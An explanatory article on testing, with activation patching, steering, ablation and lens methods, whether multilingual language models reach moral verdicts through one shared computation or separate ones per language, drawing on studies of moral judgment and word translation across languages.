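# Testing whether a language model makes one moral judgment or a separate one in each language

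## What one shared judgment would mean and how to test for it

A multilingual language model can answer the same moral question in many languages. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, can find which internal parts of a model produce an answer by changing the model's internal numbers while it runs and measuring how the answer changes. The same methods can show whether a model's moral verdicts in different languages come from one computation or several. No published study appears to have run the full test on moral verdicts, but there are partial tests on moral material and complete tests on simpler material such as word translation, grammar and reading comprehension.

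*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may continue with "justified" or "wrong". A Hindi version would be "मरते हुए बच्चे के लिए दवा चुराना नैतिक रूप से", continued with "सही" (right) or "गलत" (wrong). If a model favours "justified" in English and "सही" in Hindi, it may have evaluated the theft twice, using separate internal parts for each language, and reached matching results. Or it may have used the same parts to evaluate the theft in both languages, while the rest of the model expressed the result in each one. The model's answers would be the same in both cases.

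The difference matters to anyone who treats agreement across languages as a check on a model. Suppose a model's verdicts in English and Hindi are each wrong one time in ten. If the mistakes are independent, both verdicts are wrong one time in a hundred, and when the two agree, they are wrong about one time in eighty. If a single computation produces both verdicts, they are wrong together one time in ten, and the Hindi answer gives no further evidence that the English one is right. Even separate computations would not be fully independent, because they come from the same training run.

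There is behavioural evidence that passing different languages through a common route can make a model's answers agree. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies tool-using agents, which are models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools. These agents often translate a task into English before they plan. When the researchers removed the translation tool and compared outputs of matched length, agreement across languages fell in the three models that relied on translation most, but did not reliably fall in the one that relied on it least. This translation step was visible in the transcript, but a similar step inside the network would not be.

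### From a prompt to a verdict

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, and it updates that list in a stack of layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, give the dimensions for Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. The smallest has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and the largest has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers. Each layer adds something to the hidden state and passes the sum on:

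state after layer j = state after layer j − 1 + what layer j computes

Researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream, because the layers add to a running total. The layers compute with attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and neurons, which transform the information at a single token. In the example, the hidden state at "morally" starts out holding little more than the identity of that word, so attention heads must bring in information about the theft, the medicine and the child.

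The model predicts the next word from the hidden state of the last token. It multiplies that state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and gets one raw score (a logit) per token. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. The verdict score is then

verdict score = log P("justified") − log P("wrong")

A model that gives "justified" a probability of 0.12 and "wrong" a probability of 0.03 has a verdict score of log 4, about 1.4. A negative score would mean disapproval. The softmax function divides every token's exponentiated raw score by the same total, which cancels in the ratio, so the verdict score equals the difference between the two raw scores. The English score depends on the matrix rows for "justified" and "wrong", and the Hindi score on the rows for "सही" and "गलत", so the last step of the computation differs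 between languages in every model.

The first layers differ too, because the model must assemble Hindi words from different tokens. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) saw this with Arabic in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. Their models' tokenizer broke Arabic words into small fragments, and the layers up to the third were used mainly to reassemble them. Any shared evaluation would have to happen between the first and last layers.

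### Copying, adding, removing and reading

Activation patching needs two runs of the model. In the source run the model processes one prompt, and researchers save a hidden state from it. In the target run the model processes another prompt, and they overwrite the hidden state at the same layer with the saved one:

h(target run, layer j) ← h(source run, layer j)

The layers after j then run as usual on the altered state. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) write the formula with separate token positions for the two runs, which matters here because a Hindi prompt and its English translation rarely have the same number of tokens. One solution is to copy only the hidden state at the last token, since both prompts end just before the verdict. In a 34-layer model, this replaces one of the 680 hidden states that the layers output for a 20-token prompt.

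For the moral case, the target run could use the English prompt about the dying child, and the source run could use a Hindi prompt about stealing medicine to resell it at a profit. The two cases need opposite verdicts, because copying an approval into a run that already approves would leave the answer roughly unchanged. If the English verdict score drops after the copy, the later layers can use something from the Hindi state in an English run. That something may not be the verdict, because the copied state also encodes the topic and the output language.

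Steering changes a hidden state without replacing it. Researchers run the model on positive examples, such as approved acts, and on negative examples, such as condemned ones. They take the difference between the average hidden states and add it in a new run:

v = mean h over positive examples − mean h over negative examples

h ← h + αv

The vector v is a direction in the space of hidden states, and α sets how far to move a hidden state along it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) builds its direction from averages in this way, whereas *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) illustrates the idea with a single pair, the state for "love" minus the state for "hate". A large α can push hidden states outside the range the model normally produces and garble the text, so Schut and colleagues did not count a steered sentence as a success if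 it was incoherent or stuttered.

Ablation removes part of a model's computation to test whether the answer depends on it. Researchers can switch off an attention head, or subtract from the hidden state h its component along a direction v. If u is v scaled to length one, the subtraction is h ← h − (h · u)u. Patching and steering instead identify what can change an answer.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states without changing them and learns to tell, for example, moral from non-moral prompts. A successful probe proves that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Liga and colleagues used English prompts and could tell from the hidden states which standard a phrase fell under (morality, prudence, etiquette and so on). Yet removing the direction that carried this information weakened the moral verdict by only a few per cent. A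 sparse autoencoder, another tool for reading hidden states, approximates each one as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set of directions, called features.

### Four hypotheses

If evaluation is shared, the same internal components produce the verdict in every language. Early layers turn the Hindi or English text into a common representation of the case, middle layers evaluate it, and late layers produce the word for the verdict. Research on how models represent meaning in general makes this plausible. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) describes middle layers where inputs with the same meaning have similar hidden states across languages, and where intervening in English changes the output in other languages. But a model could represent a case the same way in both languages and still evaluate it differently in each.

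If the model judges separately in each language, different components produce its verdicts in Hindi and in English. It could have learned moral talk from Hindi text and from English text without connecting the two, and its verdicts would then agree to the extent that the two sets of texts do.

A third hypothesis is that the model converts prompts in other languages into English-like states. Its middle layers would turn a Hindi prompt into states close to those the English prompt would have produced, and the machinery that evaluates English prompts would then evaluate them. This is a special case of shared evaluation in which English has a privileged place, so a distinction that is poorly marked in English could be lost.

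The last hypothesis is one shared evaluation with different inputs. The model uses the same components to evaluate a case in both languages, but the Hindi prompt leads it to make different assumptions about the case, such as which society it takes place in, whether the police are honest, or what a child owes a parent. Verdicts can then differ between languages, as *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) documents, even though the model evaluates in the same way.

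Two studies of model outputs are consistent with a single evaluator whose input varies by language, but they don't establish it. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares moral ratings across nine languages. When scenarios depended on institutions and left the circumstances ambiguous, Hindi and Bengali were at one end of the range and Danish and Japanese at the other. When the text made the circumstances explicit, the differences shrank in nearly all cases. This would happen if one evaluator filled gaps in the story with guesses that depend on the language, but separate evaluators would also agree more on clearer cases. The gaps between languages did not grow significantly with the institutional distance between the societies (correlation 0.158, p = 0.206). *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports that the ranking of moral priorities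 stayed nearly the same across language conditions (mean rank correlation 0.88), while the severity of the judgments shifted. One evaluator with a shifted input could produce this pattern, and so could two evaluators with similar training. The researchers note that their instructions controlled the language of the written rationale but not the computation behind it.

### Whether the middle layers work in English

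The conversion hypothesis goes back to an experiment on Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. Wendler and colleagues gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, "fleur", to translate. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden state after every layer instead of only the last. This shows which word the model would print if it stopped at that layer. In the 80-layer model, the first 40 layers gave no sensible word. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English version of the answer, here "flower", was more probable than the Chinese one, and only the last ten layers favoured Chinese.

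Wendler and colleagues found that most of each middle-layer state lay in directions that the logit lens cannot detect. They proposed that the middle layers hold concepts that are merely closer to English words than to words in other languages, not that the model translates into English and thinks there. Schut and colleagues went further, with evidence from longer texts and four other models. Nouns and verbs tended to appear in English before they appeared in the output language, while grammatical words mostly did not. Steering vectors made from English sentences also worked better than vectors made from the output language, even when the output was French or Mandarin. These vectors pushed the text towards topics such as animals, so the result does not show whether English vectors for approval and disapproval would have the same advantage.

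Later work weakened the English-only reading. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), models with substantial Japanese training showed Japanese words in their middle layers when they processed Japanese. Harrasse and colleagues trained a small 12-layer model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and no English. Its features were still shared most widely across languages in the middle layers, around 5 and 6, as in their English-heavy models. So shared middle layers do not require English, at least in a model of that size. Sharing may also be incomplete. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of a Llama 3 model, Japanese and Korean sentences stay partly separate from those in other languages.

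Another problem is that methods for identifying a model's internal language can disagree. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same hidden states. The logit lens pointed to English much more often than a method that compares each hidden state with the typical states of each language. On the translation prompts, the English signal was strong in Llama 2, weaker in the more multilingual Aya 23, and weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Bayazit and colleagues could not determine which method is right because nobody knows the models' true internal language, if they have one.

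He, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sparse Readout Prism* that the word read from a hidden state can depend on the language of the texts used to fit the reading tool. They used the Jacobian lens (introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*), which estimates from a collection of texts how a small change in a hidden state would shift the model's later output. They fitted one lens on English texts and another on Chinese texts, then applied both to the same hidden state while the model processed a Chinese question about the capital of the UK. The English-fitted lens gave "London" and the Chinese-fitted lens gave "伦敦". On one of the two models they tested, the two lenses gave different top words for 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1 to 10% for two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language.

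An English word in a lens reading is weak evidence that the model converts a Hindi dilemma into English. To support that hypothesis, an intervention must show that activations and directions taken from English runs change the judgment in Hindi runs, and do so more effectively than Hindi ones do in English runs.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Copy a state from one language into a run in another | Add a moral direction from one language in another | Remove that direction |
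|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluation | The verdict moves towards the source case, about as far as with a same-language donor | Moves the verdict about as much as the local language's own direction | Weakens the verdict in both languages by a similar share |
| Separate evaluation | The verdict does not follow the source case, or the output breaks down | Little more effect than a random direction of the same size | Weakens the verdict only in the language that supplied the direction |
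| Conversion into English-like states | Hindi states work in English runs only from the layer where they have become English-like | English directions work in Hindi, as well as Hindi directions or better | Removing the English direction weakens both languages; removing a direction found in early Hindi states weakens only Hindi |
| Shared evaluation, different inputs | The verdict follows the source case, including the part that comes from its cultural assumptions | Moves the verdict in both languages, from different starting points | Weakens both; removing the language or culture signal instead narrows the gap between them |

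These are clean cases, and real effects come in degrees. That is why the table compares each cross-language effect with a same-language one.

A model that evaluates separately in each language can still pass tests for shared evaluation. Suppose its Hindi and English components each compute a verdict, then store it along the same direction because the layers that choose the final word use a common format. Copying a late hidden state from one language to the other would transfer the verdict. Adding the direction would shift the verdicts in both languages, and removing it would weaken both. All these results would favour shared evaluation, even though the model computed each verdict separately. To detect this, researchers have to test the components that compute the verdict before it is stored. They can ablate the attention heads that produce the English verdict and measure whether this also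 impairs the Hindi one.

The opposite error is to take a failed copy as proof of separate evaluation. The hidden state at the last token can also carry the output language. Dumas and colleagues saw this in word translation with Llama 2, where the source run translated into Italian and the target run into Chinese. Copying the state after one of layers 12 to 16 made the model give the target run's word in Italian. Only copies from about layer 16 onwards transferred the source run's word as well. In a moral test, copying a state from a Hindi prompt might make the model answer an English prompt with "गलत" ("wrong"). An experimenter who tracked only the English words "justified" and "wrong" would miss that the verdict had transferred.

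A hypothesis can also be true of some prompts and false of others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses interchange interventions, a formal version of patching. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, swaps one of its variables between two inputs, and checks whether the same swap inside the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. The usual score is the share of input pairs on which the two match. In one test on a small network trained to evaluate a logical formula, a proposed location for the formula's answer scored about 0.78. The failures were systematic because the location tracked only one part of the formula, which was enough whenever the other part was false. Similarly, a language model could share one evaluation across languages for dilemmas about theft but not for dilemmas about duties to parents, and an average over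 both would hide the difference.

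## Choosing scenarios and measuring the verdict in each language

Each of the four hypotheses predicts how a verdict will change when researchers intervene on the model. To test these predictions, they need cases that are the same in both languages and a measure of the verdict that does not favour either language.

### Writing the same case in two languages

A test set contains the same scenarios in each language, such as the theft of medicine for a dying child described in both English and Hindi. Researchers usually write or collect the scenarios in one language and translate them, and translation can alter the case. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and used a language model to translate them into colloquial Chinese. In one post, a sister-in-law lives at home while her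 mother pays many of her bills. In the Chinese version, the sister-in-law is around sixty and "lying flat", slang for giving up on effort and ambition. The slang adds a criticism that is missing from the English, so a model that sided with the poster more readily in Chinese might only be reacting to that phrase.

The researchers checked their translations with software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. The English posts and their Chinese versions averaged 0.71, where 1 means identical. Such scores are a weak check. "Frenemy" and its Chinese counterpart "plastic sister" scored only 0.43, although the translation is good, and a single altered detail that reverses a verdict may barely lower the score of a long story. Two bilingual readers also reviewed a sample. Repeating the experiment with a second translator is more informative. When the researchers did this with Google Translate,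 the average gap between all-English and all-Chinese conditions shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The difference between the two translators was not statistically significant (p = 0.188), but translation could still explain a good part of the gap.

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, took more precautions. They produced four machine translations of each story, read the ones an automatic screen flagged, set aside 71, and used two per story. They wrote the questions separately in each language. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* used only direct translations for its ambiguous scenarios, so that freer phrasing in one language could not explain a difference in ratings.

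Model-generated scenarios need checking even before translation. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, generated 12,000 two-option dilemmas with GPT-4o. A second model checked them and proposed edits to 4,055, some because the options were mislabeled.

A model may also understand one language less well than another. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, tested several older models on short moral cases with agreed answers. Llama 3 8B answered 88.3% of them correctly in English and 65.2% in Vietnamese. Part of that gap probably comes from misreading rather than a different moral view. Researchers can screen for this by asking the model a factual question about each scenario, such as who took the medicine and for whom, and dropping any scenario where it answers that question wrongly in either language.

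### A fixed answer format in balanced order

In the example from the previous section, the model completes a sentence with "justified" or "wrong" in English, or with "सही" or "गलत" in Hindi. These words are not exact counterparts. "सही" also means "correct" and occurs in many nonmoral contexts, so the model may give it extra probability whatever the scenario.

Yes/no questions have a similar problem, which Huang and colleagues measured with 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages. They asked models to begin with "yes" or "no" and continue with a full sentence, then checked whether the first word and the sentence gave the same verdict. The two disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and 31.3% of replies to negative ones ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). What "yes" confirms after a negative question varies by language and by model. Even after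 plain questions, every model favoured "no" in every language, though how strongly varied by model and language.

A safer format attaches each verdict to a letter, for example "X: What he did was acceptable. Y: What he did was unacceptable", and asks for one letter. In the same study, models' judgments by letter correlated at 0.92 across stories with their judgments in free sentences. Letters also let researchers read the same output tokens in every language, which removes one difference between English and Hindi runs.

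Models also have biases when choosing between lettered options. Huang and colleagues found a slight preference for the second option, and a preference for whichever option repeated the evaluative word in the question. Agarwal and Choudhury found a much stronger bias in the smallest Llama 3.2 models, with one and three billion parameters. These models mostly picked whichever option came first and showed no clear moral preference, so they are useless for this test even if their internals are easy to study.

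For these reasons researchers present each item in both orders. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does this for every pair of situations, and notes that order also affects human moral judgments. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) independently varies the polarity of the question, the letter that stands for each verdict, and which verdict is printed first. This separates the model's moral stance from its preference for a letter or a position. One bias remains after this balancing, a preference for the affirmative or the negative verdict itself.

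Varying the letters also helps with patching. If X means "acceptable" in the source run and Y means "acceptable" in the target run, then copying a state from a source run where the model answered "acceptable" would push it towards X if the state carried only the letter, and towards Y if it carried the verdict.

### The verdict score

With letters as answers, the verdict score becomes

verdict score = log P(letter for "acceptable") − log P(letter for "unacceptable")

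and the probability of "acceptable", counting only the two permitted answers, is

P("acceptable") = 1 / (1 + e^(−verdict score))

In an invented example, a model is asked in English whether stealing medicine is acceptable. Its score is 0.7 when "acceptable" is the first option and 1.7 when it is the second. The average, 1.2, is the verdict score for the item, and half the difference, 0.5, measures the model's preference for the second position. A verdict score of 1.2 converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or 77%, for "acceptable". If the average for the same item in Hindi is −0.4, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or 40%, so the model leans towards approval in English and condemnation in Hindi. These percentages ignore any probability that the model gives to other words, so researchers should drop items where the two answer letters together receive little probability.

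Scores are better than percentages for measuring the effect of interventions. Lowering a score from 1.2 to −0.4 cuts the probability from 77% to 40%. Lowering it by the same 1.6, from 5.0 to 3.4, cuts the probability only from 99.3% to 96.8%, so an equally strong intervention looks negligible.

A gap of 1.6 between the English and Hindi scores could mean that the model is stricter in Hindi about everything, which would lower Hindi scores by about 1.6 on every scenario, or that it judges this particular scenario differently. Subtracting each language's average score over all scenarios separates the two explanations. The distinction matters because a constant shift leaves the ranking of scenarios intact, and one shared evaluator with a language-dependent threshold could produce it.

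### Measuring noise and sorting the items

A model's verdict can change even when the language stays the same. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) placed morally irrelevant text in front of scenarios from three existing collections. Compared with neutral text, negative text made models less likely to choose the pro-social option, and positive text made them more likely. Since translation changes every word, wording alone should produce some difference between languages.

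To find out how much wording affects the verdict, researchers write several paraphrases of each scenario in each language. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) shows how to design them, using seven versions of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would kill one person and save five. Each version addresses a particular concern. One reverses the order of "Yes" and "No" in the instruction. Another describes the situation in full instead of saying "You know the Trolley Problem", in case the name triggers a trained answer. If three English paraphrases of the medicine case score 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and three Hindi ones score −0.8, −0.4 and 0.0, the gap between languages is larger than the spread within either. A hundred scenarios in two languages, with three paraphrases, two orders and two ways of assigning the letters, make 2,400 prompts.

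The researchers can then sort the scenarios by whether the model gives the same verdict in both languages. Scenarios with matching verdicts suit the experiment from the previous section, because it is clear in advance which way the score should move. That experiment copies a Hindi state about theft for profit into the English run about the dying child. Researchers can use the scenarios with different verdicts to trace the difference between the languages. They can run the same scenario as both source and target, which keeps the topic and facts constant, and look for the layer at which a Hindi state begins to shift the English verdict towards the Hindi one.

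A test set with only items that get the same verdict in every language would make it too easy to conclude that a model's evaluation is shared, since two separate evaluators would also agree about obvious wrongs. Huang and colleagues compared a model's judgments with its own in another language and with other models' in the same language. On acceptable stories, the model's judgments correlated more strongly with its own in another language (0.79) than with other models' (0.69), and the same was true of contested stories (0.70 against 0.62). On clear violations the two correlations were similar (0.43 and 0.46), because every model condemned them.

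Many of the disagreeing items, by contrast, will have scores near zero, where a small change of wording can flip the verdict. If researchers select items because their scores happened to differ between languages in one run, some of the gaps will shrink in the next run without any intervention. To avoid this, they should select items with one set of paraphrases and run the experiment on another.

### How much verdicts vary between languages

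Dilemmas that get different verdicts in different languages are common. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* tested 13 models on 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. Nine of the models judged each dilemma in all four combinations of English and Chinese for the story and the rationale, which is the reasoning a model writes before its verdict. In one story, a woman tells her parents that her brother has a daughter outside his marriage. A model working entirely in English found her at fault for violating his privacy, but the same model working entirely in Chinese cleared her because she had acted out of concern for family truth.

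On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the rationale language moved the share of "at fault" verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the story language moved it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were 6.9 and 3.3. But changing the story language flipped roughly as many individual verdicts as changing the rationale language. Averaged over the nine models, changing either one flipped about 18% of verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas. On the Chinese dilemmas, the story language flipped 16% and the rationale language 13%. Flips caused by the story language went in both directions and largely cancelled out in the averages, so an experimenter looking for scenarios where the verdict differs between languages has to compare verdicts scenario by scenario. The researchers ran each prompt once, so the flips include those that a paraphrase in the same language would have caused.

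*One Model, Many Morals* covers more languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. It tested 13 open-weight models on three translated collections of scenarios and on UniMoral, whose scenarios and human judgments came from speakers of each language. On the collections that originated in English, models reversed their English verdicts in Spanish for 18% of items, in Russian for 20%, and in Chinese for 21%. On UniMoral, agreement with the human majority, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The researchers conclude that translation cannot be the main cause of the differences. That is reasonable, but each UniMoral score measures agreement with a different group of people, and the low Hindi score may reflect poor comprehension of Hindi as much as a different moral view.

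The explanations varied less between languages than the verdicts did. For the best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers had another model rate which ethical theories each explanation drew on. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, came first in five languages, and duty-based reasoning came first in the sixth, Hindi. A single evaluator receiving different inputs could produce this combination of similar reasoning and different verdicts. But the prompts may also explain some of the similarity, because in every language they told the model which kind of ethics to apply, such as justice or utilitarianism.

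Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, built C-Voices, a dataset of dilemmas about twelve Chinese social values, including the rule of law, patriotism and integrity. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write the dilemmas in Chinese on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*. In each dilemma, one option upholds a value and the other sacrifices it for short-term or personal gain. Two annotators screened 19,200 dilemmas and kept the 14,400 that both approved. The team translated these into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, and one graduate reviewer per language proofread the translations. With the Chinese originals, the dataset has 86,400 instances. Xu and colleagues built it mainly to find directions for steering, but they also measured the models before any intervention by asking each one to rate from 0 to 4 how much the value-upholding option resembled its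 own choice. The table shows the average ratings, evidently rescaled to a maximum of 100.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |

Mistral-7B varied by 28 points between languages and Qwen3-8B by fewer than five, so Mistral-7B would give a study of disagreement plenty of cases. In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to build resorts that would bring growth but damage wildlife habitats. Mistral-7B rated the decision to build 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

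In C-Voices, the option that upholds the value is always option A, so a model that prefers the first option would appear to support Chinese social values when choosing between the two. The ratings avoid this problem because the model sees only one option, but they cannot distinguish a model that endorses the value from one that rates everything highly.

Other results show more stability across languages. Agarwal and Choudhury gave GPT-5-mini dilemmas that set honesty, justice and autonomy against each other in pairs. It preferred honesty to justice in 56.8% of cases in English and 64.5% in Hindi, the largest gap in the study, but it preferred the same value in each pair in all five languages. In Huang and colleagues' data, a model's judgments correlated at 0.88 on average with its own judgments in another language, and at 0.81 with those of other models in the same language. Huang and colleagues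 caution that this similarity in measured answers is not evidence of a language-free internal state.

### Why patching starts at the last token

After choosing items, researchers must decide which hidden states to copy. The English and Hindi prompts have different token counts, so their tenth tokens may not belong to corresponding words.

Matching the words does not solve the problem, because word order affects what each hidden state can contain. In "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", "Stealing" comes first. Attention brings information only from earlier tokens, so the hidden state there holds nothing about the medicine or the child. In the Hindi version, "मरते हुए बच्चे के लिए दवा चुराना नैतिक रूप से", "चुराना" ("stealing") comes after the words for the child and the medicine, so its hidden state can represent the whole act. Copying the hidden state from English to Hindi would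 therefore move different information than copying it from Hindi to English.

Copying the state at the last token of the prompt avoids this. By then the model has read the whole scenario in either language, and the next token it produces is the answer. Researchers can also end every prompt with the same tokens, such as the marker that chat models use to open a reply, so that the copied state comes from the same token in both runs. The verdict score then measures how the copy changed the answer.

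This works only when the model answers immediately, as it does with the C-Voices prompt, which asks for the rating before the reason. *One Model, Many Morals* asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the nine models in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* wrote out their reasoning before they gave a verdict. The first token after the prompt is then the first word of the reasoning, and the verdict may come hundreds of tokens later. A copied state can still influence the verdict, because later tokens can attend to the altered position, but they also attend to the unaltered scenario and to everything the model has written since. Two runs will usually produce different texts, so the experimenter has to sample many and compare how often each verdict appears.

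Alternatively, researchers can fix the written reasoning and patch the last token before the verdict. But if the reasoning already states a conclusion, this mostly tests whether the model can read a conclusion in Hindi and use it in English, and reveals little about how the model reached that conclusion.

The written reasoning does not fully determine the verdict either. When the story stayed in the same language, switching the reasoning from English to Chinese flipped 19.3% of the verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas. The switch still flipped 14.5% in the quarter of cases where the English and Chinese reasoning were most similar. The flip rate fell to 2.9% when the explanations also matched closely, but the models wrote those explanations after the verdict, and a model that reverses its verdict will explain it differently. Similar reasoning can therefore lead to different verdicts in the two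 languages, although a similarity score may miss the one sentence that made the difference.

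## Copying internal states from one language to another

Dumas and colleagues first used the test on single words in 2024, to find out whether Llama 2 has one internal representation of a concept such as BOOK or a separate one for each language. A test of moral verdicts can follow most of the same steps.

### Two translation runs

Each prompt lists five word translations and a sixth word, and ends where that word's translation should come. In the source run the model translates "Buch" (book) from German to Italian, after examples such as "Dorf" and "villaggio" (village). In the target run it translates "citron" (lemon) from French to Chinese. The runs differ in the word and in both languages, so the answer after a copy shows what the copied state contained. The possible answers are lemon in Chinese (柠檬), lemon in Italian ("limone"), book in Italian ("libro") and book in Chinese (书).

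Dumas and colleagues calculated the probability of each answer by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all acceptable translations, which they took from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. For example, "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all count as French translations of "shop". They skipped pairs of concepts whose translations shared a first token, because its probability would have counted towards both answers.

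In one experiment, researchers copied the state at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, in the 32-layer Llama 2. Across 200 pairs of prompts, built from 41 source words and 38 target words, the most probable answer depended on which layer's state they copied.

| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer | What came from the source run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 (lemon, Chinese) | Nothing that changes the answer |
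| 12 to about 16 | "limone" (lemon, Italian) | The output language |
| About 17 to 31 | "libro" (book, Italian) | The output language and the word |

In layers 0 to 11, the state at the last token mainly marks where a translation should go. Copying it from these layers left the answer intact even when the source prompts contained random words in random languages. From layer 12 the state specifies Italian, but it lacks the word until attention heads bring it over from "Buch" between about layers 16 and 20. If the state is copied from layer 12 onward but before this happens, the target run still takes "citron" from its own prompt and translates it into Italian as "limone". This effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, so those models probably determine the language and the word closer to the same time.

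*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) extends the experiment to phrases and short sentences. French puts "car" before "green", and Dutch puts "green" first. The researchers copied states from a run that translated "red chair" into Dutch to a run that translated "green car" into French. When they copied states at early layers, Llama 3 8B's next word was still "voiture" (car). It became "verte" (French for green) from layer 14, "groene" (Dutch for green) from layer 17 and "rode" (Dutch for red) from layer 19. Word order changed before language, and language before content, in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. A moral test can avoid these shifts in grammar and language by having the model answer with a letter.

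### Averaging a concept over several languages

Two accounts fit the pattern for single words. In the first, the model represents a concept separately from the language used to express it. It determines that the output language is Italian, identifies the concept BOOK, then produces the Italian word. In the second, every representation of a concept is specific to one language, so the model has separate representations of BOOK for German and French, and a separate translation routine for each pair of languages.

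Dumas and colleagues then changed the copying position, inserting the state from the last token of "Buch" at the last token of "citron", at a chosen layer and every layer after it. When the copying started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered 书 ("book"), translating the copied German concept into Chinese, the target run's language. But a model with a German-to-Chinese routine would do the same, so both accounts predict this result.

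To separate them, the researchers ran five source prompts about the same concept, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They averaged the five states and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese run. If each state is the sum of a shared concept part c and a language part l, then

average state = (1/5) × [(c + l₁) + … + (c + l₅)] = c + (l₁ + … + l₅)/5

and the concept survives at full strength. If concept and language are entangled, there is no common c to survive. The average is a blend of five language-specific vectors, and the model has no routine for translating out of a blend, so the probability of 书 should drop.

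Averaging a concept's internal states across several languages improved the model's translation of that concept. Dumas and colleagues suggest that averaging works like a majority vote, since the word in some languages may point to the concept less clearly than in others. Averaging over five different lists of examples for the same German–Italian pair brought no gain, so the benefit came from the mix of languages. The improvement also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Models could also define a concept from its averaged state, and these definitions were about as close to the dictionary's as those they wrote when given the word itself, or closer.

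This is good evidence for shared concepts, but it assumes that language-specific routines would fail on a weakened, mixed input. If they instead responded in proportion to their input, five separate routines would each produce a fifth of the answer, and the fifths would add up to the whole. Neural networks do not generally respond in proportion to their input, so interference is more likely, but the experiment does not rule out the proportional case. Another weakness is that one of the five input words was Chinese, the language in which the target run had to answer.

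Dumas and colleagues tested only very simple concepts, and they caution that more complex ones might behave differently. They did not test language-specific concepts such as "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods. A moral case differs even more from a simple concept like BOOK, because the verdict depends on who did what to whom and why.

### When shared concepts appear in training

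Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging test on 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B saved during its training. They used 398 nouns from a dataset with human translations and scored the whole translated word instead of only its first token. They also excluded English and both languages of the target run from the average. For a French-to-English target run, that left 42 pairs of source languages.

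From early training snapshots onwards, the averaged concepts produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation did for most language pairs. If EuroLLM starts with separate concepts for each language and then merges them, it must do so very early in training. The gains were smaller for output in Russian, which has a smaller share of the training data, than for output in Chinese or English.

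Körner and colleagues also copied internal states from prompts in which the model merely repeated an English word. English makes up half of EuroLLM's training data for most of its training, so these states should be the best formed. They did work best early in training when the output was English. When the output was Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. If the model converted every concept into English, these states should have worked best throughout.

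The researchers then read the translations and found that some of the gains came from settling the meaning of ambiguous words, not from better translation. Averaging selects the sense that most languages share. For example, the French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model sometimes translated it as "avocado". With the averaged state, it gave "attorney", the expected answer, because the other languages have no word that covers both meanings. The translation of the Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow" for the same reason.

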